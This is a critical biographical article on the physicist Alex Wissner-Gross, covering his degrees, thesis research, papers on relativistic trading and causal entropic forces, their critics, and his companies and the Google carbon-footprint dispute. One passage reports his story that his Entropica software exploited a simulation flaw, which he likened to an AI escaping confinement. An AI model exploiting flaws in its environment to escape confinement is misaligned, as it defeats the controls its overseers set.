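# Alex Wissner-Gross: career, companies and commentary on AI

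## Education, prizes and academic posts

Alexander D. Wissner-Gross (born 1981) is an American physicist and computer scientist who has founded and invested in technology companies. Since 2025 he has become a widely followed commentator on artificial intelligence, as co-host of the podcast *Moonshots* and writer of a newsletter that, by his own count, reaches nearly 100,000 readers. He comments on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend), superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) and the Singularity (a period of AI-driven technological change too fast for people to follow), which he says is already under way.

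Wissner-Gross's interest in the singularity predates his audience. When he was still attached to Harvard and MIT, Liao's profile in the newspaper of his old high school, *South scientist brings the future to the present*, quoted him as wanting to bring about the singularity "as friendly and as quickly as possible". Most online biographies of him repeat text that he supplied, but a good part of it can be checked against records from both universities and the organisers of his school prizes.

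### School and MIT

Wissner-Gross graduated first in a class of 225 from Great Neck South High School in New York State in 1999. His research there began because he suspected that software had reached a plateau. In an interview for Society for Science's *Society competitions provide confidence and research direction for alums’ career*, he recalled wanting to do with atoms and molecules what a programmer does with bits. He chose a layer of sand-like grains as his material. When shaken hard enough, such a layer behaves a little like a liquid and can settle into regular patterns, which he proposed using to move small objects. He holds two US patents on the idea as sole inventor, one for the system (2001) and one for the method (2002).

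Wissner-Gross studied at MIT from 1999 to 2003 and earned three bachelor's degrees, in physics, electrical science and engineering, and mathematics. The January 2004 MIT News column *Awards and Honors* lists all three.

Wissner-Gross's claim to be the last person in MIT's history with a triple major holds up well. MIT News' *Student information policy, multiple SBs discussed* (2000) reports that the committee that rules on students' degree plans decided to approve no more petitions for a third bachelor's degree from March 6 of that year. *Faculty Consider Awarding Double Majors, Not Degrees* (2008), in the student newspaper The Tech, also says MIT last accepted such a petition in March 2000. Wissner-Gross had arrived only in 1999, so he presumably filed his in his first year. In MIT News' *Three MIT students win Marshall Scholarships* (2002), Linn Hobbs, the professor who chaired MIT's Foreign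 Scholarships Committee, called him "the last student to perform a triple major". The option has not come back, and the MIT Registrar's Office now allows two majors at most. The dates show only that he was among the last, and Hobbs's statement is the only evidence that nobody with an equally early petition finished after him.

Wissner-Gross also ranked first of about 550 in his School of Engineering class, according to the CV on his website, where he links the rank to the school's Henry Ford II Scholar award. For graduate study, he accepted a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which funds doctorates in the applied physical sciences. He turned down fellowships from the National Science Foundation, the Defense and Energy departments, Stanford and Caltech.

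### The doctoral thesis

Wissner-Gross entered Harvard's physics department in 2003 and received his PhD in 2007 for a thesis titled "Physically programmable surfaces", advised by the physicist Efthimios Kaxiras. The surfaces are programmable in the sense that their make-up, or a signal sent through them, controls how the matter on top arranges itself. In *When light speed is too slow*, a profile by Harvard's engineering school, he explained that he started with a table of every way to convert one kind of physical signal (a fluid flow, a current, heat) into every other kind. Well-known research already filled many of the cells, and he looked for projects in the empty ones.

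*Dielectrophoretic reconfiguration of nanowire interconnects* (Wissner-Gross, 2006) describes an experiment in steering wires far thinner than a hair with dielectrophoresis, in which an uneven electric field polarises a neutral object and pulls it towards the place where the field is strongest. Working in the laboratory of the chemist Charles Lieber, Wissner-Gross grew silicon wires 10 to 60 micrometres long and suspended them in benzyl alcohol, which is thick enough to damp their random motion. He put the suspension on a chip with pointed gold electrodes and applied 10-millisecond bursts of alternating voltage, about ten per second. The bursts moved the wires in small steps towards the gap between two electrode tips until a wire bridged it. The longest wire he trapped measured 55 micrometres, while earlier experimenters had stayed under 15 for structures held at both ends. A single 50-micrometre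 wire raised the conductance across the gap by half at 10 volts, which showed that it carried current.

Other groups had already trapped nanowires, but Wissner-Gross added a way to move them afterwards. He set three electrodes at the corners of a right triangle and trapped a bundle of wires between the first and the middle one. When he reversed the phase of the voltage on the middle electrode, the bundle swung round within 0.25 to 0.75 seconds to join the middle electrode to the third. Restoring the phase brought it back, so the device amounted to a connection with two positions. A calculation that balanced the electric pull against the drag of the liquid had given a switching time of 0.3 seconds. About a third of the trapped wires blew apart, probably because too much current heated them, and Wissner-Gross suggested using this effect to cut off faulty components. Other researchers proposed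 the device's possible uses, such as networks of artificial synapses or circuits that replace their own broken parts, and he did not attempt them.

The second result got more press but has less evidence to support it. Diamond coatings on medical implants resist wear very well, but blood clots on them slightly more readily than on titanium or steel, and their rough spots might scrape tissue. In *Diamond stabilization of ice multilayers at human body temperature*, Wissner-Gross and Kaxiras (2007) proposed covering the diamond with a film of ice, which they tested only in computer simulations. They modelled a face of the diamond crystal whose atomic spacing matches that of ordinary ice to within 2%, and replaced a third of the hydrogen atoms that normally cap it with sodium. The simulations started with eight double layers of ice already frozen on this surface and aligned with the sodium, and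 followed the molecules for 5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at a range of temperatures. A layer counted as melted once its molecules had moved more than about 0.44 ångström relative to their original neighbours.

Six double layers of ice, 2.2 nanometres thick in total, stayed frozen at body temperature (310 kelvin), and seven, 2.6 nanometres thick, stayed frozen at room temperature. The double layer next to the diamond melted 130 degrees higher than the same layer in free ice, but the difference is large partly because the outermost layers of a free ice film melt far below the usual melting point. The average melting temperature of the whole film was 265 kelvin in free ice, 275 on diamond capped only with hydrogen and 314 on the sodium-coated surface, so most of the increase came from the sodium.

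To explain this, Wissner-Gross and Kaxiras pictured each water molecule as sitting in a bowl-shaped energy well. The charged surface sets the stiffness of the first well, $A_1$. Each further layer is held by the one beneath it, with stiffness $A_2$, and the wobble adds up on the way out. The rise in melting temperature of the $n$th double layer is then

$$\Delta T_n = \frac{\delta_L^2 a^2}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{n-1}{A_2}\right)^{-1}$$

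where $\delta_L$ is the melting threshold (0.161), $a$ the distance between neighbouring oxygen atoms in ice (2.75 ångström) and $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant. With the fitted values, 0.94 and 1.18 joules per square metre, the formula gives about 134 degrees for the first double layer and 27 for the sixth. The electric charges on the surface, worked out separately, imply a first stiffness of 1.04, give or take 0.26, which agrees with the fit.

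The simulation has obvious limits. It began with the ice already in place because, as the two physicists acknowledged, freezing is hard to simulate. It covered only five picoseconds, so a film that melts slowly could still look solid. The model also contained none of the salts and proteins that an implant would meet in blood. The simulation therefore shows only that existing ice on such a surface holds together briefly, which doesn't establish that it could coat a hip joint.

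In Harvard Gazette's *‘Hot’ ice could lead to medical device* (2007), Wissner-Gross said that he and Kaxiras were planning experiments to test the prediction and expected results within a year. His publication list includes no such results, and its last entry from the project is a provisional patent application from 2008. Ten years after the prediction, Fernández-Acebal and Plenio (2017), in *Sensing phase-transitions via nitrogen-vacancy centers in diamond*, still treated it as something that simulations suggest, and called such thin layers "exceedingly difficult" to examine. Their paper, also theoretical, describes a possible test using a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a flaw in the diamond crystal whose electron spin physicists can set and read with a laser. Placed 3 nanometres below the surface, the centre would interact with the hydrogen nuclei in the water above. In ice the nuclei stay in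 place, and the centre would exchange polarisation back and forth with them within microseconds. In liquid water they move past quickly, and the centre would lose its polarisation over about 2 milliseconds, a signal easy to tell apart from that of ice.

Later work with such sensors is only indirectly relevant. Experimenters often detect a hydrogen signal from clean diamond, and they commonly attribute it to either a film of hydrocarbons or solid-like water about a nanometre thick. *Depth Determination of Individual Shallow NV-Centers via Spin-Lock NMR* (2026) finds that water alone is unlikely to explain its measurements. By contrast, Greverse's *Natural Diamonds Carry Ultra-Thin Ice-Like Water Layers* (2026), a popular-science article and a weak source, describes a Chinese team's report of ice-like water a few molecules thick on natural diamond at room temperature. Neither deals with the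 sodium-coated surface, so the 2007 prediction still appears to be untested.

The Harvard Gazette reported that Wissner-Gross's work on ice won a silver award for graduate students from the Materials Research Society and a Dan David Prize scholarship from Tel Aviv University, though his CV lists the scholarship under future energy. His thesis as a whole received the 2008 Thesis Prize, according to *Alex Wissner-Gross, PhD*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of its former fellow.

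### Posts at Harvard and MIT

After the doctorate, Wissner-Gross was a Ziff Fellow at Harvard from 2008 to 2010, a research affiliate of the MIT Media Laboratory from 2010 to 2019, and a fellow and associate of Harvard's Institute for Applied Computational Science from 2012 to 2021. These dates come from Wissner-Gross's CV.

The Ziff fellowship was a postdoctoral research post. According to the Harvard University Center for the Environment's *Alex Wissner-Gross*, he worked with the computer scientist Matt Welsh on ways for computers to monitor and manage their own environmental footprint, and used a sensor network he had built to model the footprint of the entire internet. His first well-known company, CO2Stats, dealt with the same subject.

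The other two positions were looser affiliations. People who hold such titles usually earn their living elsewhere. They join in a laboratory's projects and have access to its staff and facilities, but they are not professors and often receive no salary. Wissner-Gross ran companies throughout this period and also published his two papers with the mathematician Cameron Freer. His biography says he "has taught at Harvard and MIT", which is accurate, though the teaching was modest in scale. He was a teaching fellow in introductory mechanics in 2006, created and taught a January course on computational science ventures at Harvard between 2012 and 2015, and has given guest lectures at both universities. As an MIT student in 2001, he created and taught the January programming contest now known as Battlecode.

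All three affiliations have ended, although the Hertz Foundation still describes him as a research affiliate of the Media Lab. His CV lists two lighter university roles as current: alumni expert in residence at MIT and judge in a Harvard innovation contest.

### The biography beside the CV

Wissner-Gross has published several versions of his short biography. The table compares an earlier version and the current one with the entries in his CV.

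| Subject | Short biography | Entry in the CV |
|---|---|---|
| USA Computer Olympiad, 1998 | "won" (earlier version; absent from the current one) | Second in the finals; first in the autumn open contest |
| Intel Science Talent Search, 1999 | "won" (earlier version; absent from the current one) | Tenth place |
| Marshall Scholarship | Graduated "with a Marshall Scholarship" (both versions) | Declined |
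| Patents | 26 "issued, pending, and provisional" (earlier); "granted 26 patents" (current) | Six patents, eleven applications, nine provisional applications |

Both contest claims are loose, but the Olympiad one is harder to defend. Society for Science, which organises the talent search, confirms that he came tenth and itself writes that he "won 10th place"; MIT News also called him a winner in 2002. He won a round of the Olympiad and made the US team for the 1998 International Olympiad in Informatics, but he came second in the national final. The overview at the top of his CV nevertheless lists him as the Olympiad's winner, three pages before the entry that contradicts it, and this became "First Place" in the biography at the Harvard University Center for the Environment. The current version is better for dropping both claims.

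Wissner-Gross did win a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain. MIT News reported the award in 2002, along with his plan to study physics and biochemistry at Cambridge, but he went to Harvard instead. The phrase "with a Marshall Scholarship" was therefore true when he graduated, but most readers will take it to mean that he used the scholarship.

The current wording on patents is worse than the old. The list on his website has 26 entries, seven of which have US patent numbers. The seventh, on reconstructing where the electrodes for a heart recording were placed, is listed in the CV as an application but became a patent in 2023. Some of the ten remaining applications, most of them for equipment in shops, may also have become patents without his updating the list. The nine provisional applications cannot themselves have become patents, because the US patent office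 does not examine provisional applications, which lapse after a year. Even if every full application had succeeded, the total would be seventeen patents.

The count of "128 major distinctions" is also generous. Earlier biographies gave 80 and then 102, and the CV's list includes school Latin exams, a dragon boat race in Tianjin and fellowships he declined. His thesis was described at the Center for the Environment as work on programmable surfaces, but his current biography calls it research on "neuromorphic computing, machine learning, and programmable matter" (neuromorphic means modeled on the brain). The nanowire and ice papers contain no machine learning, and they mention brain-like hardware only as a possible use for movable wires.

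## The papers with Cameron Freer

Wissner-Gross wrote his two best-known papers, one on financial trading (2010) and one on the physics of intelligence (2013), with the mathematician Cameron Freer. Freer received a PhD from Harvard in 2008, a year after Wissner-Gross, so they probably overlapped there as graduate students. Both held posts at MIT when they wrote the trading paper. Freer studies what computers can calculate about chance. ML Anthology's *Freer, Cameron* lists a 2010 paper on whether a computer can, in principle, do a certain kind of statistical inference, and a 2020 paper on a method for simulating rolls of a loaded die.

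### Relativistic statistical arbitrage

Statistical arbitrage means trading on two prices that drift apart and then return to each other. For example, shares in one company may trade in both New York and London. Each price moves up and down, but the gap between them keeps closing, a property economists call cointegration. When the New York price is unusually high and the London price unusually low, a trader sells in New York, buys in London and reverses both trades once the gap closes.

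The trader has to act while the gap is open, and no price can reach another city faster than light. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010) pointed out in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage* that a typical trade by then took under 500 microseconds, while light needs 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth. Harvard SEAS used the example of New York and London, which are roughly 3,000 miles apart. Light in a vacuum covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds, but price data takes about 50 milliseconds through fibre-optic cable.

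Even at the speed of light, a London price takes 16 milliseconds to reach a computer in New York, and the computer's order takes another 16 to get back, so it trades in London on a price that is 32 milliseconds old. A computer halfway across the Atlantic receives prices from both cities after 8 milliseconds, and its orders arrive 8 milliseconds later, so it trades in both cities on prices that are 16 milliseconds old.

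Whether the halfway point is better depends on how the prices move, since the New York computer has no delay on its New York trade. Wissner-Gross and Freer used a standard model in which random shocks push each price away from its long-run average and the price returns at its own speed. They then looked for the place from which the expected gap would be widest when the orders arrived. If prices swing quickly, by similar amounts and in opposite directions, the best place is a weighted midpoint:

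$$\delta t = \tau\,\frac{a_y}{a_x+a_y}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time light takes to travel between exchanges $x$ and $y$, $\delta t$ is the time it takes to travel from $x$ to the best site, and $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the speeds at which the two prices return to their averages. The best site is closer to the exchange whose price returns to its average faster. If London prices returned to their average twice as fast as New York prices, the best site for the computer would be 2,000 miles from New York and 1,000 miles from London.

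The result depends on sharp, temporary price swings. If prices only decayed smoothly towards their averages, the same equations would put the best site at one of the exchanges. For the type of swing that Wissner-Gross and Freer worked out, the time between swings must be at least about 5 milliseconds for London and Paris, which are 1.1 milliseconds apart at the speed of light, and about 300 milliseconds for exchanges on opposite sides of the globe. Real markets easily meet this condition, since the gap between cross-listed shares takes one to five days to halve. The model also assumes that signals travel at the speed of light by the shortest route over the Earth's surface, and it leaves out trading costs.

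In the paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer also raise the obvious objection that two computers at the exchanges could together carry out any plan agreed in advance for the one in the middle. They replied that an exchange can't confirm in real time that a distant exchange has received an offsetting order. This matters because exchanges require less collateral when an opposite position elsewhere offsets the trader's risk. A computer in the middle sends both orders at once, and a trusted auditor there could certify this to each exchange. The case for a trading computer in mid-ocean therefore depends on collateral rules as well as on the speed of light.

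To draw a map, Wissner-Gross and Freer needed the return speed at each exchange. They had no direct measurements, so they assumed it rises in proportion to how quickly shares there change hands. Using 2008 figures, they plotted the best site for each of the 1,326 pairs among 52 major exchanges. Many sites fell in the ocean or in places with few cables. According to *Physics could help financial traders* (2011), Wissner-Gross then looked for nearby land, such as Nova Scotia for trades between New York and Europe.

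Wissner-Gross and Freer also considered a long chain of such sites, each trading with its neighbours. Slow price changes would travel along the chain much more slowly than light, and changes faster than the rate at which traders close gaps would die out before reaching the next site. They compared this to the way a material like glass slows or scatters light. They derived the effect from equations and did not test it on market data.

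In Inside Science's *Relativistic Trading* (2010), Freer said the two were talking to financial firms about licensing the technology. Jonathan Brogaard, a specialist in high-frequency trading at Northwestern University, thought that such a network would bring differing prices together faster. A US patent followed in 2014, and Wissner-Gross lists Freer as its first inventor. Neither the talks nor the patent establishes that anyone traded from such a site. The underlying problem also concerned regulators. James Angel, a director of two stock exchanges, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that observers in two places can see different best prices at the same moment, which makes it hard to enforce rules requiring brokers to get the best price.

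### Causal entropic forces

In physics, entropy measures how many ways the parts of a system can be arranged. Gas spreads through a box because far more arrangements are spread out than bunched in a corner. Similarly, a stretched chain-like molecule contracts because it has more possible shapes when crumpled. Physicists call this pull an entropic force, and its strength is the temperature multiplied by how steeply entropy rises in a given direction.

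Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, extended the idea from present arrangements to future paths. They considered every path that a system could follow from its present state over a fixed time, and defined an entropy over those paths:

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

This is large when probability spreads over many different paths and small when a few paths are nearly certain. The causal entropic force is then

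$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $F$ is the force, and $X_0$ is the present state of the system.
- $\tau$ is the horizon, or how far ahead the paths run.
- $\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))$ is the probability of the path $x(t)$ given the starting point $x(0)$, and the integral runs over all paths.
- $S_c$ is the causal path entropy, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant.
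- $\nabla_X S_c$ is the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and how steeply it rises.
- $T_c$, the "causal path temperature", sets how hard the force pushes. The experimenter chooses it.

The force therefore pushes a system towards states with more possible futures. One can picture the calculation as launching many random futures from the present state, each starting with a small random push. The force is an average of those first pushes, weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths they make reachable. It vanishes if the time horizon is zero, if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random, or if the surroundings are the same everywhere.

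Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four miniature worlds. They built each world, chose which objects the force acted on, and set the force's strength and time horizon.

The force pushed a single particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A particle that only diffused would end up near the centre on average, but its most likely position would still be its starting point.

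In the cart-and-pole example, the pole hung from the cart and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. An upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy, so more futures are open to it. This happened when the force was strong enough to supply the energy to lift the pole and the time horizon was longer than the pole's natural half-swing. Both conditions depend on the pole, so someone has to match the settings to the task.

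In the tool-use simulation, a large disc stood for an animal and a small one for a tool, while a second small disc sat inside a tube too narrow for the large one. The force acted only on the large disc, which knocked the tool disc into the tube and released the disc inside. Wissner-Gross and Freer set the sizes and starting positions by hand. Path diversity included the movements of all three discs, so releasing the trapped disc increased it.

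In the cooperation example, two discs sat in separate compartments, each near a handle on a shared string. Pulling the string brought a third disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose masses and drag that made a joint pull far stronger than a single one, and starting positions that required the discs to time their pushes. Although the force acted on each disc independently, the two discs lined up, pushed at the same time and brought in the third.

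Wissner-Gross and Freer write that, to their knowledge, the two puzzles are the first standard animal cognition tests to be completed by a simple physical process. That claim is generous, since the tests given to chimpanzees and rooks also require the animal to work out how the apparatus behaves. In the simulations, the force was calculated from the rules of the simulated world, so no learning was needed. Wissner-Gross and Freer do suggest that real agents would have to learn a model of their surroundings and sample futures from it.

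The science writer Philip Ball (2013) noted another limit: nothing makes real particles obey such a force, and the researchers simply imposed it. They suggested that evolution might favour organisms that behave as if it existed.

### Entropica and the TED talk

Entropica was the software behind the demonstrations, and Wissner-Gross made much larger claims for it than the paper did. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he called the theory "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and said the software determined its own objective. In *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, Hewitt (2013) credited the approach with "remarkable predictive power". Outside scientists were more reserved. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper a provocative but honest attempt at big questions, and the computer scientist Jeff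 Clune wanted to understand the mechanism better.

In his TED talk, Wissner-Gross said the formula was probably the closest thing he had seen to an E=mc² for intelligence. He played a video in which Entropica balances the pole, plays Pong against itself, keeps a social network connected, sends a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal and makes money trading stocks. The trading claim is much weaker than it sounds because, according to later narration, the stock is simulated and moves within a range, so buying low and selling high is bound to work.

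Wissner-Gross also cited computer Go as evidence, saying in the talk that the best programs try to maximise future options. But in io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he said they choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. Those programs sample many futures, but they count wins, and winning is the kind of explicit goal that Entropica supposedly doesn't need.

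Wissner-Gross argued that goals emerge from the drive to keep options open. In his view, a player tries to win at chess because winning brings opportunities outside the game, much as someone goes through a narrow tunnel to reach open country. This explains why an agent might accept fewer options for a while, but not how to make it pursue a task that brings it no extra options.

Wissner-Gross argued that intelligence may itself arise from an urge to control all possible futures, reversing the usual order in fiction, where machines become intelligent and then seek control. He told io9 that in an early experiment with a pogo stick, Entropica had broken the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular pattern, and he likened this to an AI escaping confinement. A simpler explanation is that the software exploited a programming flaw. He returned to the idea's implications for AI safety in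 a 2015 essay.

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that a company he had founded was exploring uses in robotics, economics and defence, and Ball called Entropica his new start-up. Wissner-Gross's CV lists no company of that name, only a provisional patent application from 2012 for a "causal entropy engine". In the paper, he and Freer promised to make the simulation software available online.

### Critics

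In May 2013 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the work in The New Yorker. They argued that the physics was made up, that the demonstrations were hand-picked toy problems far from real applications, and that the theory offered no general way to make a system do what its programmer wants.

Ball had at first protested against their article, but he partly changed his mind after watching the Entropica video. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), he still defended the paper, arguing that physicists often ask what would happen under a made-up law because it helps them see which features of a theory matter. He objected to the video because it set the discs beside real animals and offered little evidence for its claims. He concluded that Entropica remained "an interesting bit of exploratory physics". Davis suggested to him that the dispute was partly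 between disciplines, because physicists value a short equation that produces something like intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers care about how much a theory can explain or do.

The toy-problem criticism seems right, based on the published evidence. Four small simulations with hand-chosen settings can show that the force sometimes produces clever-looking behaviour, but not that intelligence in general works this way.

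Hilbert Kappen, a physicist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, raised a more basic problem. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula gives no force at all in the cases that the paper describes. If a system moves in small time steps and receives a random push at each one, the entropy of its future paths is the sum of the entropies of the steps. For bell-curve noise with variance $\nu$ in one dimension, each step contributes

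$$s=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\nu)$$

The system's position does not appear in this expression. If the noise is the same everywhere, as in the paper's examples, every starting point has the same path entropy, so the gradient and the force are both zero. Shrinking the time steps to zero doesn't help, because the entropy becomes infinite. One can instead measure entropy relative to some reference motion, but the paper doesn't specify one.

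Position would matter if the walls absorbed particles, because a particle near a wall would lose some of its possible futures. But Kappen pointed out that in the paper's examples particles bounce off the walls, which folds a path back without changing its entropy. He allowed that the argument might fail for the tool and cooperation puzzles if some of the moving parts were hidden from the calculation, but not for the particle or the pole.

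Kappen's objection implies that something other than the stated formula may have produced the behaviour shown in the simulations. The paper's derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the permitted region, so the software may have discarded those paths. The walls would then act as absorbing walls, and the particle's move to the centre would result from how the program handled the walls. This is a more serious criticism than the charge of overreach, because it concerns the equation itself.

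Enrique Canessa of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste claimed priority. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) compared Wissner-Gross and Freer's main equations with similar ones he had published in 2004. The equations do resemble each other, but Canessa's concern the probabilities of a system's states. Wissner-Gross and Freer were new in using future paths. The general form, temperature times a change in entropy, was already standard.

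### Empowerment and later work

A closer forerunner is "empowerment", which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed in 2005 and which the 2013 paper does not discuss. It too rewards an agent for keeping its options open. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the definition:

$$\mathcal{E}_t=\max_{P(A)} I(A_{t:T};O_T)$$

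$A_{t:T}$ is the agent's sequence of actions from time $t$ to time $T$, and $O_T$ is what it then observes. $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions.

Causal entropic forcing and empowerment differ in how they treat randomness that the agent can't control. Suppose an agent stands in front of a screen of flickering static. Many different futures are possible, so path entropy is high, but the agent's actions don't affect them, so empowerment is zero. Empowerment is therefore closer to what Wissner-Gross called future freedom of action in his talk. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) generalises empowerment and shows that one version amounts to causal entropic forcing in which the agent controls only its first action and ignores variation that it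 can't influence.

Other researchers have reused the idea without treating it as a physical law. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats it as a statement about an observer's ignorance. An observer who assumes that an animal is equally likely to take any of the paths open to it can predict which way it will probably turn now. This version avoids the objection that no such force exists in nature.

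Recent work mostly treats the 2013 paper as one theory among several. Kiefer mainly compares empowerment with two other accounts of how agents can act without outside rewards, and he mentions causal entropic forcing as a relative of empowerment. Andrecut's *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) restates the formula as an example of agents that plan ahead, then shows that simple order can arise without planning. His simulated agents wander at random on a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. They form long chains that span the grid once agents fill about 46% of it, compared with 59% for agents that are placed at random and stay put. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a paper on life and agency, also cites the 2013 paper.

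## Companies, from CO2Stats to Physical Superintelligence

Wissner-Gross has run companies since 2006, when he was a doctoral student. His CV names four that he founded: Maxtile, Enernetics, Gemedy and Reified. A fifth, Physical Superintelligence, launched in 2026. The best documented are Physical Superintelligence and Enernetics, whose product CO2Stats drew him into an international dispute about Google.

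### CO2Stats

CO2Stats estimated a website's carbon dioxide emissions and offset them for the owner. Wissner-Gross founded it in 2007 with Tim Sullivan, then an art history student at Yale, and they ran it from an apartment in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Greentech Media, they launched a prototype in October 2007 and the full service the following August. That summer they took part in Y Combinator, a programme that gives start-ups money and advice.

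Scientific American's *Dirty Google searches* identifies Wissner-Gross as co-founder and chief technology officer of Enernetics, which it describes as charging businesses for CO2Stats, a website service. His CV lists Sustainable Travel International as buying Enernetics in 2016. Y Combinator's *CO2Stats* dates the acquisition of CO2Stats to December 2016 but doesn't name a buyer, so the buyer's name comes only from his CV. Neither source gives a price.

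To use the service, a site owner added JavaScript that ran in each visitor's browser and recorded where the visitors and servers were. Y Combinator lists the other inputs as the type of computer, the size of the window and monitor, the size and duration of downloads, and the local mix of fuels. These matter because a large monitor draws more power than a small one, and electricity from coal causes far more emissions than electricity from a dam.

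Wissner-Gross's main finding was that visiting a simple web page produces about 20 milligrams of CO2 per second, rising to about 200 for a page with video or complex images. The lower figure equals 72 grams an hour. John Buckley of the consultancy carbonfootprint.com estimated that just running a PC produces 40 to 80 grams an hour, so most of the 20 milligrams probably came from the visitor's own computer. Wissner-Gross himself told the trade site Datamation that visitors' computers account for most of the footprint of any site with more than 50,000 page views a month.

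This means the size of the footprint depends partly on how it is counted, because many of those computers would have been on anyway. It also limits how much a site's owner could reduce the footprint. CO2Stats advised its customers to compress their images and scripts, but this mainly reduces the work of servers and networks, which account for the smaller part of the total.

For the rest, CO2Stats bought renewable energy certificates each month. A certificate is tradable proof that someone generated a certain amount of renewable electricity. Site owners could display a badge that visitors could click to inspect the certificates. The service cost $5 a month for sites with fewer than 10,000 monthly page views and $29.95 for those with up to a million.

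Wissner-Gross said in January 2009 that about 5,000 websites had signed up and that the number was growing by about 30% a month (Buderi, 2009, *Tempest in a Tea Kettle*, on the business news site Xconomy). At the lowest price, 5,000 sites would bring in $25,000 a month, but the number of sign-ups doesn't show how many owners paid. He and Sullivan received a US patent on their footprint monitor in 2014.

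### The dispute over Google searches

On January 11, 2009, the Sunday Times of London reported that a typical Google search generates about 7 grams of CO2. The article's subheading credited Wissner-Gross with finding that two searches use as much energy as boiling a kettle for a cup of tea. That night Google (2009) replied that the number was many times too high and put an average search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours and 0.2 grams of CO2.

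Over the next two days, Wissner-Gross denied that the claim was his. TechRadar's *Scientist* quotes him as saying that the newspaper "had an axe to grind with Google" and that he had no idea where it got its statistics. He suggested to Greentech Media that they came from a 2007 blog post by an employee of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. He told Xconomy that he had never studied Google and that his paper on the method, then under submission, named no companies. He also said that Google's own figure sounded reasonable.

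Jonathan Leake, one of the two reporters, then contacted Xconomy and said that Wissner-Gross had supplied the estimates, including those in a sidebar under Wissner-Gross's name. The sidebar included the words "we have calculated" and gave a figure of 5 to 10 grams per search. When Xconomy asked again, Wissner-Gross acknowledged that he had given Leake publicly available statistics from other people's research. He maintained that passing them on did not make them his or mean he endorsed them, and that he had never approved the words "we have calculated". Leake agreed that the newspaper had added that phrase in editing, but said it matched what Wissner-Gross had told him by phone and that nobody had changed the numbers. On January 14, Xconomy published a correction and removed a quotation in which Wissner-Gross said the Google statistics came out of thin air.

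The denial is therefore partly true. Wissner-Gross probably had not calculated a figure for Google, since his method depended on code that site owners installed, and he had no access to Google's data. But he said he didn't know where the newspaper got its numbers, which is hard to reconcile with his later admission that he had provided them. He also gained from the attention. The writer Nicholas Carr pointed out that he had a commercial interest in the subject, and Wissner-Gross said that many people had signed up for CO2Stats since the article.

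The numbers differ mostly because they measure different things. *Googling not green?* (2009), a blog post that reproduces part of the Sunday Times article, includes two other estimates that show this.

| Source of the estimate | CO2 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.2 g per search | Google's servers, plus work done beforehand such as building the search index |
| John Buckley, carbonfootprint.com | 1 to 10 g per search | Depends on whether the user has to start the PC |
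| Chris Goodall, author on climate technology | 7 to 10 g per search | Assumes 15 minutes of computer use |
| Sunday Times | 7 g per search | Probably includes the user's computer |
| Wissner-Gross | 0.02 g per second | A visit to a simple web page, mostly the user's computer |

At Wissner-Gross's own rate, 7 grams equals nearly six minutes of browsing, and Google's 0.2 grams equals ten seconds. So 7 grams could be a fair estimate for a session of searching and reading the results, but it is about 35 times too high for the search itself. The energy researchers Mills and Koomey (2009) also thought the higher number probably included the searcher's computer. They wrote to the newspaper that it had quoted Mills out of context and that its figures were only speculation, because nobody had yet done a competent peer-reviewed study of the internet's whole footprint. They also wrote that the newspaper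 had since accepted 0.2 grams.

Google produced its own figure and also had an interest in the answer. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its AI assistant Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than the 0.3 watt-hours it gave for a search in 2009. Both estimates left out the user's device.

Wissner-Gross continued to be credited with the 7-gram figure. In May, Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009) repeated the lower figure and equated one cheeseburger with 15,000 searches. The Register's *Google blames cheeseburgers for destroying the planet* (2009) contrasted Google's figure with 7.5 grams calculated by "Harvard prof Alex Wissner-Gross". He was a postdoctoral fellow and, by his account, had not calculated any such figure.

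### Maxtile, Gemedy and Reified

The other three companies are harder to describe because his CV gives each only a line, with no products, customers or revenue. Maxtile, which ran from 2006 to 2011, was a software incubator, a firm that develops several young software businesses at once. The CV lists two buyers, Surf My Ads in 2007 and ISC/Mindhive in 2011, and presumably each bought part of it. In 2009 GreenMonk, an environmental blog, called him chief technology officer of "Maxtility", which may be the same business under another name.

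Gemedy, which he founded in 2011 and still leads, makes "intelligent government systems". It was probably the company he described in 2013 as exploring uses of causal entropic forces in defence and robotics, since his CV lists only one other company for that year, Enernetics. The CV also lists a 2014 supplier award from the military contractor Northrop Grumman and several later papers on military uses of AI. These suggest that he did real work for defence customers, but the CV doesn't connect the award or the papers to Gemedy by name.

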